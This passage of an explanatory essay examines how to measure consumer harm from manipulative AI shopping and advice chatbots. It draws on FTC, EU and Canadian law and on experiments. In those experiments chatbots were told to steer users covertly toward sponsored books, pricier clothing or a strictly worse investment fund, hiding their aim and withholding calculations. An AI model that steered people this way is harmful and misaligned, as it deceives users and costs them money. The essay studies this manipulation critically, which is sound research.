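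The 1 billion dollar penalty is even further from a count of losses. Amazon agrees in the order that this money is a penalty owed to the government and "is not compensation for actual pecuniary loss". The 2.5 billion dollar total combines this penalty with a refund fund, and neither is an estimate of what Prime's screens cost customers.

### When American law requires a loss

The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices, but it has an explicit test of injury only for unfair ones. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

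In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be "substantial", and that emotional distress ordinarily is not. Taking fifteen dollars from each of several million people would qualify. It is often harder to establish whether they could have avoided the loss. An unfairness claim on behalf of the newspaper's readers would be weak because most of them seem to have accepted the risk knowingly, whereas a customer who never saw that she was joining had no chance to avoid the charge.

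ROSCA does not require proof of injury. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, it requires a company that sells a subscription online to disclose the important terms clearly, obtain express consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Judge Chun's finding about billing details applies equally to customers who were happy with Prime and those who did not know they were paying for it. In the terms used earlier, the law can punish a faulty process without evidence of a harmful outcome.

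ROSCA also matters for refunds because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The case concerned a payday lender that disclosed only in small print that its loans renewed automatically unless borrowers opted out. A lower court had ordered the lender to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the section of the FTC Act the agency had relied on lets courts stop a practice but not order repayment. The FTC can still seek refunds under a different section, mainly where a company has broken a specific rule or after the agency has first won an administrative case. A breach of ROSCA counts as breaking a rule, so the FTC could seek both refunds and a penalty in the Amazon case.

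The FTC would find it harder to act against a chatbot that deceived Dana into buying a branded lamp. ROSCA would not apply, because the lamp is a one-time purchase. Unless some other rule covered the sale, the FTC could ask a court to stop the practice but would have to go through a longer administrative process to get her money back. If the same chatbot signed her up for monthly deliveries of light bulbs, ROSCA would apply just as it does to a sign-up screen.

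The FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have added more detailed duties, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The Amazon order imposes some similar duties for ten years. Amazon must give customers a clear button for declining Prime, without wording such as "No thanks, I don't want free shipping", and must let them cancel through the same medium they used to join. If the FTC issues an amended rule, its requirements will replace those in the order.

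### Distorted decisions and significant harm in European law

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the European Union's main law on unfair selling, a practice is generally unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice is misleading if it causes, or is likely to cause, the average consumer to make a decision about a transaction that she would not otherwise have made. Both tests concern the practice's effect on consumers' decisions, and an authority does not have to show that anyone lost money.

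This is close to what experiments measure. Luguri and Strahilevitz increased sign-ups by changing only the screens, which is direct evidence of distorted decisions even if everyone ended up pleased with the plan. The European test avoids the problem of deciding what Prime was worth to each customer. Loss becomes relevant again when an individual wants compensation. Since 2022, EU law has required member states to make compensation available to consumers harmed by unfair practices.

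The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The system must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or actually distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A parallel ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation also requires significant harm.

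Under the Act's preamble, significant harm includes serious damage to financial interests and can build up over time, but the preamble gives no amount in euros. Dana's 3-dollar loss on a lamp would surely fall short. A forgotten subscription of 139 dollars a year is less clear, because a loss that is only a nuisance to some households would pay for a week's food in others. Most experiments on AI manipulation involve stakes of a few dollars. They can show that a chatbot distorts decisions, which is what the 2005 directive requires, but they provide little evidence of whether it would do the kind of harm that Article 5 prohibits. The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of the year. Its planned subjects include dark patterns and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

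In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia put a figure on a loss caused by a chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline refused the reduction and denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal held it liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare. Moffatt did not have to show that the chatbot was designed to manipulate. The award is based on what Moffatt would have paid if the chatbot's answer had been true. The figure could be different if it were based on what Moffatt would have done after a correct answer, because a passenger who would have flown at full fare anyway would have lost nothing.

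## Shopping with an AI assistant: sponsored books and a 15-euro budget

The tribunal in the Air Canada case could calculate Moffatt's loss by subtracting one fare from another. Researchers who study shopping chatbots can rarely do the same, because they usually don't have a second figure to compare with the first.

### Two novels by the same author

When Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) wrote *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, they knew of no earlier study of whether chatbots could influence what people buy. In January 2024 they asked 528 people in Britain to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, which had similar prices and customer ratings on Amazon. Participants first had ten minutes to talk to a shopping assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant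 had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* in one group and *Kafka on the Shore* in the other. It also had instructions not to lie.

Nobody bought or received the book they chose, so the stakes were hypothetical, although participants could earn bonuses by answering questions about the books. The experiment therefore tested only whether participants' choices of book could be steered.

Werner and colleagues report that about 36 percent of participants would have picked the other book if the assistant had promoted that one instead. This figure is the difference between the group that was steered toward one book and the group that was steered toward the other. For example, if 68 of 100 people choose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant promotes it, and 32 of 100 choose it when the assistant promotes the rival, the difference is 36 points. Most other experiments compare people who were steered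 with people who were not, which would give a smaller number. If people with a neutral assistant would have split evenly, each group moved only 18 points. The researchers left out a neutral group because they assumed its result would always fall halfway between the other two. But an assistant might be good at selling one novel and have little effect on sales of the other, and then the neutral result would be close to that of one group.

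A conversation printed in the paper shows what a loss might look like. A participant said they mostly liked fantasy and crime. The assistant, which had to promote *Norwegian Wood*, conceded that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats and fish falling from the sky, was closer to fantasy. It then praised the participant's openness to new genres and recommended *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel, anyway. A reader who took this advice in a real shop would pay about the same for a book that probably suited them less, or might discover a kind of novel they had never tried, and the amount they spent would not show which had happened.

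### A catalogue with random sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, replaced the two novels with a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle books, priced from $2.99 to $10. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and promised each a copy of the book they chose. Whenever a participant asked for suggestions, the chatbot retrieved five titles, and the software randomly marked one as sponsored. Some participants instead used a search page that showed ten titles at a time, two of them sponsored.

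There were five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary results page with the sponsored titles at the top and no label.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored title first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Chat with persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored title strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.
- **Persuasion with labels:** the same push, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" next to the promoted books.
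- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored title so subtly that nobody would notice, and to describe all the books at similar length.

The researchers also randomly assigned each chat user to one of five models: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen3 235b (Alibaba).

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
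|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The software chose at random which books were sponsored, so readers who simply picked the book they liked best would have ended up with a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. The rate with search, 22.4 percent, is statistically indistinguishable from that. So when Salvi and colleagues report that persuasion nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices compared with search, they are comparing it with a page whose placement of sponsored books had hardly any effect. The 20 percent baseline is more informative, because it implies that the persuasive chatbot moved at least 41 of every 100 participants to a book they would not otherwise have picked.

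Conversation alone explains little of this. A chatbot that only placed the sponsored title first did about as well as the search page, and instructing it to persuade added 34 points. The five models did not differ significantly within any version of the shop, but with only about 80 people per model in each version, the experiment could have missed sizeable differences. In the persuasion version, the rate ranged from 47.6 percent for GPT-5.2 to 67.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

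The persuasive chatbots relied mostly on emphasis. They described sponsored books in 67 more words, on average, than other books. They added warnings and caveats to the other books far more often, and described many of them in one flat sentence that gave no reason to read them. They rarely made claims that the catalogue proved false. Participants were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot had been unenthusiastic about the alternatives. This does not prove that the lack of enthusiasm caused the choice, but it suggests looking for harm in how chatbots describe the alternatives. In the invented lamp shop, Dana's largest loss came from a bot that criticized the lamp she would have bought. A reader loses in the same way if the chatbot puts her off a book she would have loved.

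### Labels and noticing

Labels and a warning lowered the share of sponsored choices from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules modelled on existing online shops are far from sufficient. The estimate is too imprecise to show that labels have no effect, because its margin of error, after correction for multiple comparisons, runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The researchers also tested the labels on newly recruited people in February 2026, about two weeks after the unlabelled version, so the comparison was not fully randomized. Their conclusion holds despite both problems, because even a 15-point fall would leave about 46 percent of readers choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the baseline.

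To measure detection, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The persuasive chatbot's score of 17.9 percent is low mainly because only 22.3 percent of its users reported any bias. Those who did averaged about 80 percent.

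About 11 percent of participants reported bias even when the chatbot or search page had only put a book first. The search users among them named the right books about as often as chance would predict, so 11 percent is roughly the rate of false alarms. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, only 14.6 percent reported bias, although that chatbot doubled the rate of sponsored choices compared with the baseline.

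In the earlier experiment, by contrast, 61 percent of participants recognised that the assistant was steering them. Werner and colleagues had told everyone that it served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they offered a bonus for correct answers about the steering. Participants also had only two books to watch. Detection rates depend on the hints people get and may also depend on the wording of the question. In the labelled version, three in five people reported no bias after reading a warning and seeing the labels, but some of them may have thought that openly labelled promotion did not count as bias.

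In the Murakami experiment, participants who recognised that the assistant was steering them still tended to choose the book it was promoting, though the steering had a somewhat weaker effect on them than on those who didn't notice it.

### Whether a sponsored book was a worse book

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, it is easy to measure how much the assistant steered readers towards them, but unclear what readers lost, if anything. On average, a sponsored book was as expensive, as popular and as relevant to the reader's request as the four books shown with it, so nothing in the design made it a bad choice.

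A reader could still lose by taking the sponsored book. Suppose the chatbot shows Dana five novels, which would be worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 dollars to her. If she can tell from the descriptions which one she will enjoy most, she picks the 5-dollar novel. A chatbot that always talks her into the sponsored novel, which is equally likely to be any of the five, leaves her with one worth 3 dollars on average, so she loses 2 dollars. But if she can't judge novels from their descriptions and would have picked more or less at random, her own choice would also have been worth 3 dollars on average, and the chatbot does her no harm. Its success rate is the same in both cases, so to measure the harm an experimenter would also have to know how well readers choose on their own.

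Participants' own ratings did not show a loss. On a five-point scale, their confidence that the book was a good fit averaged 3.85 with search and 3.79 with the persuasive chatbot, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, they gave these ratings before reading the books, and shortly after a chatbot had told many of them how well the book matched their tastes.

In a real shop, publishers would pay to have their books promoted. A publisher could target the readers most likely to enjoy its books, which would make the steering more effective and probably less harmful. Salvi and colleagues mention this possibility as a reason their experiment may understate the persuasive effect. Alternatively, the platform could promote the books that earn it the highest margin, with worse results for customers. Sponsorship was random in the experiment, so the results don't show the effect of either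 strategy.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

All the books were free to participants, so choosing one did not show that they valued it. To test whether they did, Salvi and colleagues let each participant keep the chosen book or exchange it for 1 dollar. Someone who keeps the book gives up a dollar for it, so it must be worth at least that much to them at that moment.

The researchers set the offer at 1 dollar after a pilot. When they offered 2 dollars, nearly everyone took the money. When they offered 1 dollar, about 35 percent kept the book, so the share could rise or fall between groups. They therefore chose the amount for statistical sensitivity, and it does not mark a line between a good purchase and a bad one.

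| Version | Kept the book, before debriefing | Kept the book, after debriefing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 points |

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatbot users would keep their books more often than search users, but before the debriefing none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the chatbots really convinced people, since people who had only given in to pressure would have readily taken the cash.

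The data rule out the possibility that every reader the persuasive chatbot moved ended up with an unwanted book. If that had happened to all 41 in 100 of them, and everyone else had behaved like the search users, the share of readers keeping their book would have fallen to about 20 percent. Instead, it was 4.6 points higher than with search, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 5 points.

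Offering readers a choice between the book and 1 dollar can miss large losses. If the chatbot moves a reader from a novel worth 5 dollars to her to one worth 2, she keeps the book in either case. If it moves her from one worth 80 cents to one worth 10, she takes the dollar in either case. The test detects a loss only when the value of the book to her falls from above 1 dollar to below it. An experimenter could detect more of these losses by asking about a series of amounts, from 25 cents to 10 dollars, and carrying out one of the decisions at random. That would give an estimate of what the book was worth to each participant, and the averages for persuaded and unpersuaded readers could differ even if both groups responded identically to an offer of 1 dollar.

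The chatbot may also have changed how much people value their books, which the test relies on, and a series of amounts would not solve this problem. A reader who has just heard that a thriller is perfect for her will want to keep it, whether or not she enjoys it a week later. Overselling could raise the share of people who keep their books while poor matches lower it, and the two effects could cancel out. The obvious remedy is to repeat the offer, or at least the question, after people have had time to read.

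Across all five groups, about two thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Few of them would have paid the full price, so a bookseller should not expect sales to respond in proportion to the 61.2 percent, which is a share of choices among free books. The same participants had rated their chance of reading the book within a month at between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, where 4 meant "likely". Perhaps some planned to keep the dollar and borrow a copy, but it seems more probable that they gave high ratings because saying one will read a book is easy. This weakness of rating scales led researchers to use costly choices.

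### After the truth came out

At the end, the researchers explained the experiment, showed participants which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. Only this second choice counted for payment. The share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. With search, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

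Only people who had kept their book could give it up, so the five points may understate how often they did. In the persuasion group without labels, 26 of about 152 gave up their book, or one in six, and 5 people switched the other way. Among search users, 10 of about 133 gave up theirs. Salvi and colleagues stress that the large majority stood by their choice.

These switches are hard to read as purchases that participants regretted once they knew the facts, because those in the labelled group had known all along which books were sponsored, yet just as many of them changed their minds. Users of the placement chatbot also gave up books, though it had described every title neutrally and barely influenced what they chose. Their fall of 3.2 points is not clearly smaller than the 5.2 points in the persuasion group. The groups with a fall had all used a chatbot and then received a debriefing that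 presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the fall to reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels manipulated. If they are right, some readers gave up books they would still have enjoyed. A reader who takes the dollar out of annoyance with the chatbot, giving up a book worth 3 dollars to her, is 2 dollars worse off, and the immediate cause is the debriefing. A reader who takes it because she now sees that the chatbot oversold a book worth 60 cents to her is 40 cents better off. The keep-or-cash test records both choices in the same way.

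After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants who had kept a book its retail price in cash, which was at least $2.99. Those who had preferred the money got $1. Nobody knew this while the experiment was running, so it does not affect the results. But total payments would be a misleading measure of harm, because participants who trusted the chatbot's pitch and kept their book received more than those who gave it up.

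### Fifteen euros for a piece of clothing

Price played no part in these book choices, since a reader could take a 10-dollar novel as easily as a 3-dollar one. The experiment therefore could not show whether chatbots make people spend more. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) tested this by giving 265 participants in a laboratory 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Participants kept whatever they did not spend, so choosing a more expensive T-shirt left them with less money.

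Participants shopped in one of four ways. The control group used ordinary online search. Two groups took advice from standard chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The fourth group used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget. It told one participant who wanted a black T-shirt that the cheaper ones were an option, but asked "why not invest just a bit more" in something that would last longer.

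All three chatbot groups spent more than the control group on average. The increase was largest with the upselling chatbot, at just over one euro, or about 7 percent of the budget, according to Zac and Gal's summary in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The 15-euro cap may have limited the increase, since someone who would have spent 14 euros anyway could add only one more.

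Neither the summary nor the paper's abstract gives the average for each group or a margin of error for the increase, which matters with so few participants. Four groups of equal size would have about 66 people each. If individual spending had a standard deviation of 3 euros, which is plausible for a 15-euro budget, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about one euro, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to close to two euros. With a standard deviation of 2 euros, the margin would be about 70 cents. The direction of the result is believable, but one euro is only a rough estimate of what an upselling chatbot costs its users.

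The comparison with search also combines several changes. Chatbot users read conversational advice instead of a list, and they saw different products because, according to Zac and Gal, Amazon's search favours items that sell in large numbers while the chatbots favoured well-known brands. The same pattern appeared when Zac and Gal queried the models on a large scale without human shoppers. The effect of the upselling instruction is the difference in spending between users of the modified ChatGPT and users of the standard one. This must be smaller than the difference between the modified ChatGPT and search, because users of standard ChatGPT also spent more than the control group.

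Nobody had told ChatGPT or Gemini to sell expensive clothes, so the extra spending with these standard chatbots is not steering in the sense defined earlier. A shopper can pay more because a model tends to recommend famous brands, without any company intending it. Her loss is the same either way, but intent would matter to a court or regulator deciding whether anyone had manipulated her.

### What customer ratings can show about quality

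Paying more is a loss only if the more expensive item is not worth the difference. Zac and Gal checked this using Amazon's customer ratings, found no meaningful difference between the groups, and concluded that conversational AI "raised prices without improving value". If ratings measured quality well, this would be strong evidence of harm, because participants would have paid more for the same quality.

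There are good reasons to doubt that equal ratings mean equal quality. People who rate a T-shirt have paid for it and tend to judge it with the price in mind. A 6-euro shirt and a 14-euro shirt can both average 4.4 stars because each is good for its price. The more expensive shirt could still be better, and even by enough to justify the extra money.

Ratings are also a poor test of the chatbot's specific claim. It told the T-shirt buyer that a better shirt would last longer, but many customers post their rating soon after the shirt arrives, before they have washed it many times. The experimenter can also learn little from an average over thousands of strangers about whether the shirt fits this participant or how much she cares about the brand. Some people enjoy owning a well-known brand, and the experimenter can't use ratings to decide whether that enjoyment should count as value if the chatbot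 helped create the wish for it.

Finally, finding no difference in average ratings is weak evidence if a difference would be hard to detect. If most popular clothes on Amazon score between 4 and 4.6 stars, the groups could have bought noticeably different shirts and still shown almost the same average. The finding does count against the possibility that the chatbots led people to products that other customers liked much better, but it doesn't settle whether shoppers got anything for the extra euro they spent.

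The experimenters could have used the keep-or-cash test, offering each participant a series of cash amounts for the item a few weeks later, to compare what the shirts were then worth to their owners with what the owners had paid. Suppose that control participants spent 10 euros on average and would sell for no less than 8, while users of the upselling chatbot spent 11 and would also sell for 8. The extra euro would then have bought nothing that its owners valued. If the chatbot users would instead sell for no less than 9, the chatbot would have cost them nothing overall. The experimenters could also have people who know neither the brand nor the price inspect and wear the shirts, which would test the garment itself but deliberately ignore the value of the label.

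Sponsored recommendations can also harm writers whose books are not sponsored. When the chatbot moves 41 readers in 100 to a sponsored book, other books lose those 41 readers, and their writers have no say in it. Zac and Gal worry that chatbots which favour established brands will make it harder for cheaper or newer products to get noticed, so that customers eventually face less choice and higher prices. An experiment in which 265 people each make one purchase cannot measure these market effects, even if it records what they spent, because that would take sales data from a whole market.

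Quality is hard to judge because books and T-shirts are worth different amounts to different people. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem by having a chatbot promote an investment fund that was strictly worse than the alternative.

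## Choosing between two funds when one is always worse

The two funds tracked the same fictional stock index and differed only in their fees, so an investor who preferred more money to less had no reason to choose the more expensive one, whatever her attitude to risk. But Greubel and colleagues made the fees hard to compare, so advice could be useful.

### Why one fund loses in every market

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth one pound. She began by choosing an amount *x*, between 15 and 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70 percent chance of rising by 30 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent. Only after fixing *x* did she see the exact fees:

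- Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9 percent of the final balance.
- Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3 percent of the final balance.

Write *S* for the amount an investor would have at the end if she put one unit into the index every period and paid no fees. Fund A invests *x* − 2 units each time and pays out 91 percent of the result, while fund B invests *x* − 6 units and pays out 97 percent:

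Payout from A = 0.91(*x* − 2)*S*

Payout from B = 0.97(*x* − 6)*S*

A minus B = (4 − 0.06*x*)*S*

*S* depends on the market but is always positive, because even six falls in a row leave some money. Which fund pays more therefore depends only on the sign of 4 − 0.06*x*, which changes at *x* = 66.7. Investors could choose only whole numbers, so fund A was better up to 66 units and fund B from 67. The gap between the funds is larger in a good market than in a bad one, but the same fund is better in both.

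As a shortcut, an investor can also express each fund's purchase fee as a percentage of *x* and add it to the fund's other fee. At 100 units, fund A costs 2 + 9 = 11 percent and fund B costs 6 + 3 = 9 percent. At 45 units, fund A costs about 13.4 percent and fund B about 16.3 percent. The shortcut gives the right choice for every *x* in this experiment, but not for every possible pair of fees.

### Who gave the advice

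Greubel and colleagues ran the experiment in April and May 2026 on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. They recruited 4,198 people and analysed 3,700, leaving out those who failed the same comprehension question twice or did not finish. Of these, 2,300 were investors, and the others played banks or advisers. The investors were in five groups:

- No advice: 300 investors chose a fund on their own.
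- Neutral chatbot: 600 investors consulted an AI adviser that had no stated owner.
- Bank chatbot: 600 investors consulted the same AI adviser, presented as their bank's. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.
- Lay adviser: 600 investors exchanged messages with another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.
- Professional adviser: 200 investors did the same with participants who said they worked as financial advisers.

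When there was an adviser, the software chose at random which fund to promote, so the promoted fund was the better one for about half the investors. Investors received their final balance in real money, plus a fixed £2.50, and participants earned £4.46 on average for about 14 minutes. The German Association for Experimental Economic Research gave ethics approval, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

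Both chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and had the investor's *x* and both sets of fees. When the researchers asked the model to find the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn amounts, it was right 99 percent of the time. In the experiment, however, they instructed both chatbots, including the one presented as neutral, to steer undecided investors subtly towards the assigned fund, never to recommend the other one, and never to reveal the assignment. They also told the chatbots to avoid calculations unless the investor asked for a simple one, and to say it was impossible if asked for all possible payouts. A calculation would have shown at once which fund was worse, so besides arguing for a fund, the chatbots were withholding the investor's best way to check their advice.

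The experiment did not include an honest chatbot, meaning one whose task was to find the better fund. The chatbot that promoted the better fund had the same instructions as the one that promoted the worse fund, and was right by chance. An honest chatbot would probably have helped investors at least as much, given the model's 99 percent accuracy.

### How many investors chose the better fund

| Adviser | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Difference |
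|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 34.4 percent did, so at least 29 of every 100 investors made a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Each of them ended up with less money than the other fund would have paid, whereas a similar shift in the book and clothing experiments did not show whether anyone was worse off.

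The average of 87.2 and 34.4 percent is 60.8 percent, close to the result without advice. An experimenter who ignored which fund the chatbot promoted would have concluded that the chatbot had almost no effect on the quality of investors' choices. Averaging also hides harm in Richens and colleagues' example of the two drugs.

Investors had to be matched live with banks and advisers, so the researchers ran the groups on different days. The comparison with the no-advice group was therefore not fully randomized. Of the investors without advice, 38 percent came from Africa, against 16 percent of those with lay advisers. Adjusting for such differences changed the estimated effects of the neutral chatbot by no more than about two points. The differences in the table are even more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned which fund the adviser promoted within each group.

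### Most people picked fund B anyway

The overall results don't show the large difference between investors who had put in small amounts, for whom fund A was better, and investors who had put in large amounts.

| Share choosing the better fund | A was better (*x* up to 66) | B was better (*x* from 67) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 28.1% | 87.7% |
| Neutral chatbot, better fund promoted | 74.4% | 95.0% |
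| Neutral chatbot, worse fund promoted | 15.8% | 48.4% |
| Bank chatbot, better fund promoted | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| Bank chatbot, worse fund promoted | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Lay adviser, better fund promoted | 66.4% | 91.7% |
| Lay adviser, worse fund promoted | 23.3% | 70.5% |

Without advice, most investors chose fund B whether or not it was better. The percentages imply that about 81 percent of the no-advice group chose B, and that always choosing B would have been right about 60 percent of the time. The group was right 63.7 percent of the time, which is hardly better. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for the lower management fee, a familiar rule for choosing real funds, which in this case favours B.

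This affects how to interpret the fall from 87.7 to 48.4 percent among people who had invested large amounts. The University of Bayreuth's press release, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), takes it as a sign that biased AI can mislead financially capable people. These investors did tend to score higher on financial literacy, but many of them may have reached the right answer by a rule that would have given the wrong answer at 45 units. People who rely on such a rule are presumably easier to dissuade than people who have done the calculation. The chatbot did overturn correct choices, but it is less clear that those choices were based on correct reasoning.

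The chatbot was also nearly as persuasive when it promoted the worse fund. By promoting fund A, the neutral version raised A's share by 46 points among investors for whom A was better (from 28.1 to 74.4 percent) and by 39 points among those for whom it was worse (from 12.3 to 51.6 percent).

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot than of the neutral one, but found no sign of this. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who resisted was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

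However, the disclosure gave investors little useful information. They knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund triggered it. If an investor asked about the payment, the chatbot had instructions to say that it had no information about the exact amount or structure. A suspicious investor could only ignore the advice and use her own judgement, which was right 64 percent of the time. That is hardly better than the average of 63 percent among investors who listened to the bank chatbot, because it promoted each fund about equally often. A real bank would promote whichever fund earned it more, so scepticism would help investors more often.

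More specific disclosure can work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose, support rose by 6.3 points. Half the effect therefore remained, and the study measured attitudes, with no money at stake. Still, the result suggests testing a bank disclosure that names the promoted fund, although the labels on sponsored books named the promoted titles and had little clear effect.

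Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people discount biased advice from human advisers too little even when they know about the conflict of interest, and that disclosure can make advisers feel entitled to exaggerate more. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in six experiments that disclosure can lower trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people feel obliged to serve the adviser's interests. Something similar could have happened with the bank chatbot, since investors knew that another participant's bonus was at stake. Greater distrust and a wish to help that participant might have offset each other, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

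*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites some evidence in the other direction. In a study by Farmer and Harding, explicit signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for products recommended by AI, compared with human recommendations.

### Chatbots against human advisers

The bank chatbot was more effective than lay advisers, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Lay advisers may have found the fees as confusing as investors did, so the researchers added the group with professionals.

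Professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbots than lay advisers did. With the two chatbots pooled, AI led the professionals by 6.4 points when promoting the better fund, which was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The lead was 3.6 points for the worse fund, which was not significant. Only about 100 investors received professional advice promoting each fund, so the 3.6-point estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and professionals could well be as good as the chatbots at selling the worse fund. The press release's statement that AI was more persuasive than human advisers throughout the study is well supported only for lay advisers.

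The comparison also gave human advisers more freedom than the chatbot. They had a £2.50 incentive to promote one fund but could recommend the other, while the chatbot was instructed never to do so. Some advisers may have given up their commission to warn an investor off the worse fund. Honesty cannot explain why the chatbot also did better than human advisers when promoting the better fund, but confusion might, if some advisers misjudged the fees and told investors the other fund was better.

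Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the chatbot's greater success. Investors usually sent a single message, whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot, so longer exchanges did not explain the difference. The chatbot discussed fees in 90.8 percent of conversations, compared with 80.5 percent for human advisers. Human advisers used a wider range of arguments, and 59 of them appealed to returns or performance, although both funds tracked the same index. Neither these differences nor standard measures of tone, confidence and readability accounted for the gap in success.

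The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each transcript was, from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and people 4.73. Accounting for this score reduced the gap in success from 12.2 to 2.2 points, although 6.3 points remained when the researchers also included the language measures. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, so it may rate its own style more highly. Scores from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave similar results, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out a bias that language models share. The explanation is also nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that the advice worked because it was persuasive. To learn what made it persuasive, researchers would have to vary one feature of the messages at a time.

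Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person, which may have affected their choices. Other studies disagree about the direction of this effect. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three incentivized experiments with 1,176 people and found that they followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. In a field experiment at a German savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that adding a human adviser could make customers more willing to follow AI advice. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, kept the facts and the recommendation constant and found that participants rated advice in the style of a certified planner above advice in the style of an AI on nine of ten questions. However, they collected only ratings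 of short written scenarios, which may not predict what people do.

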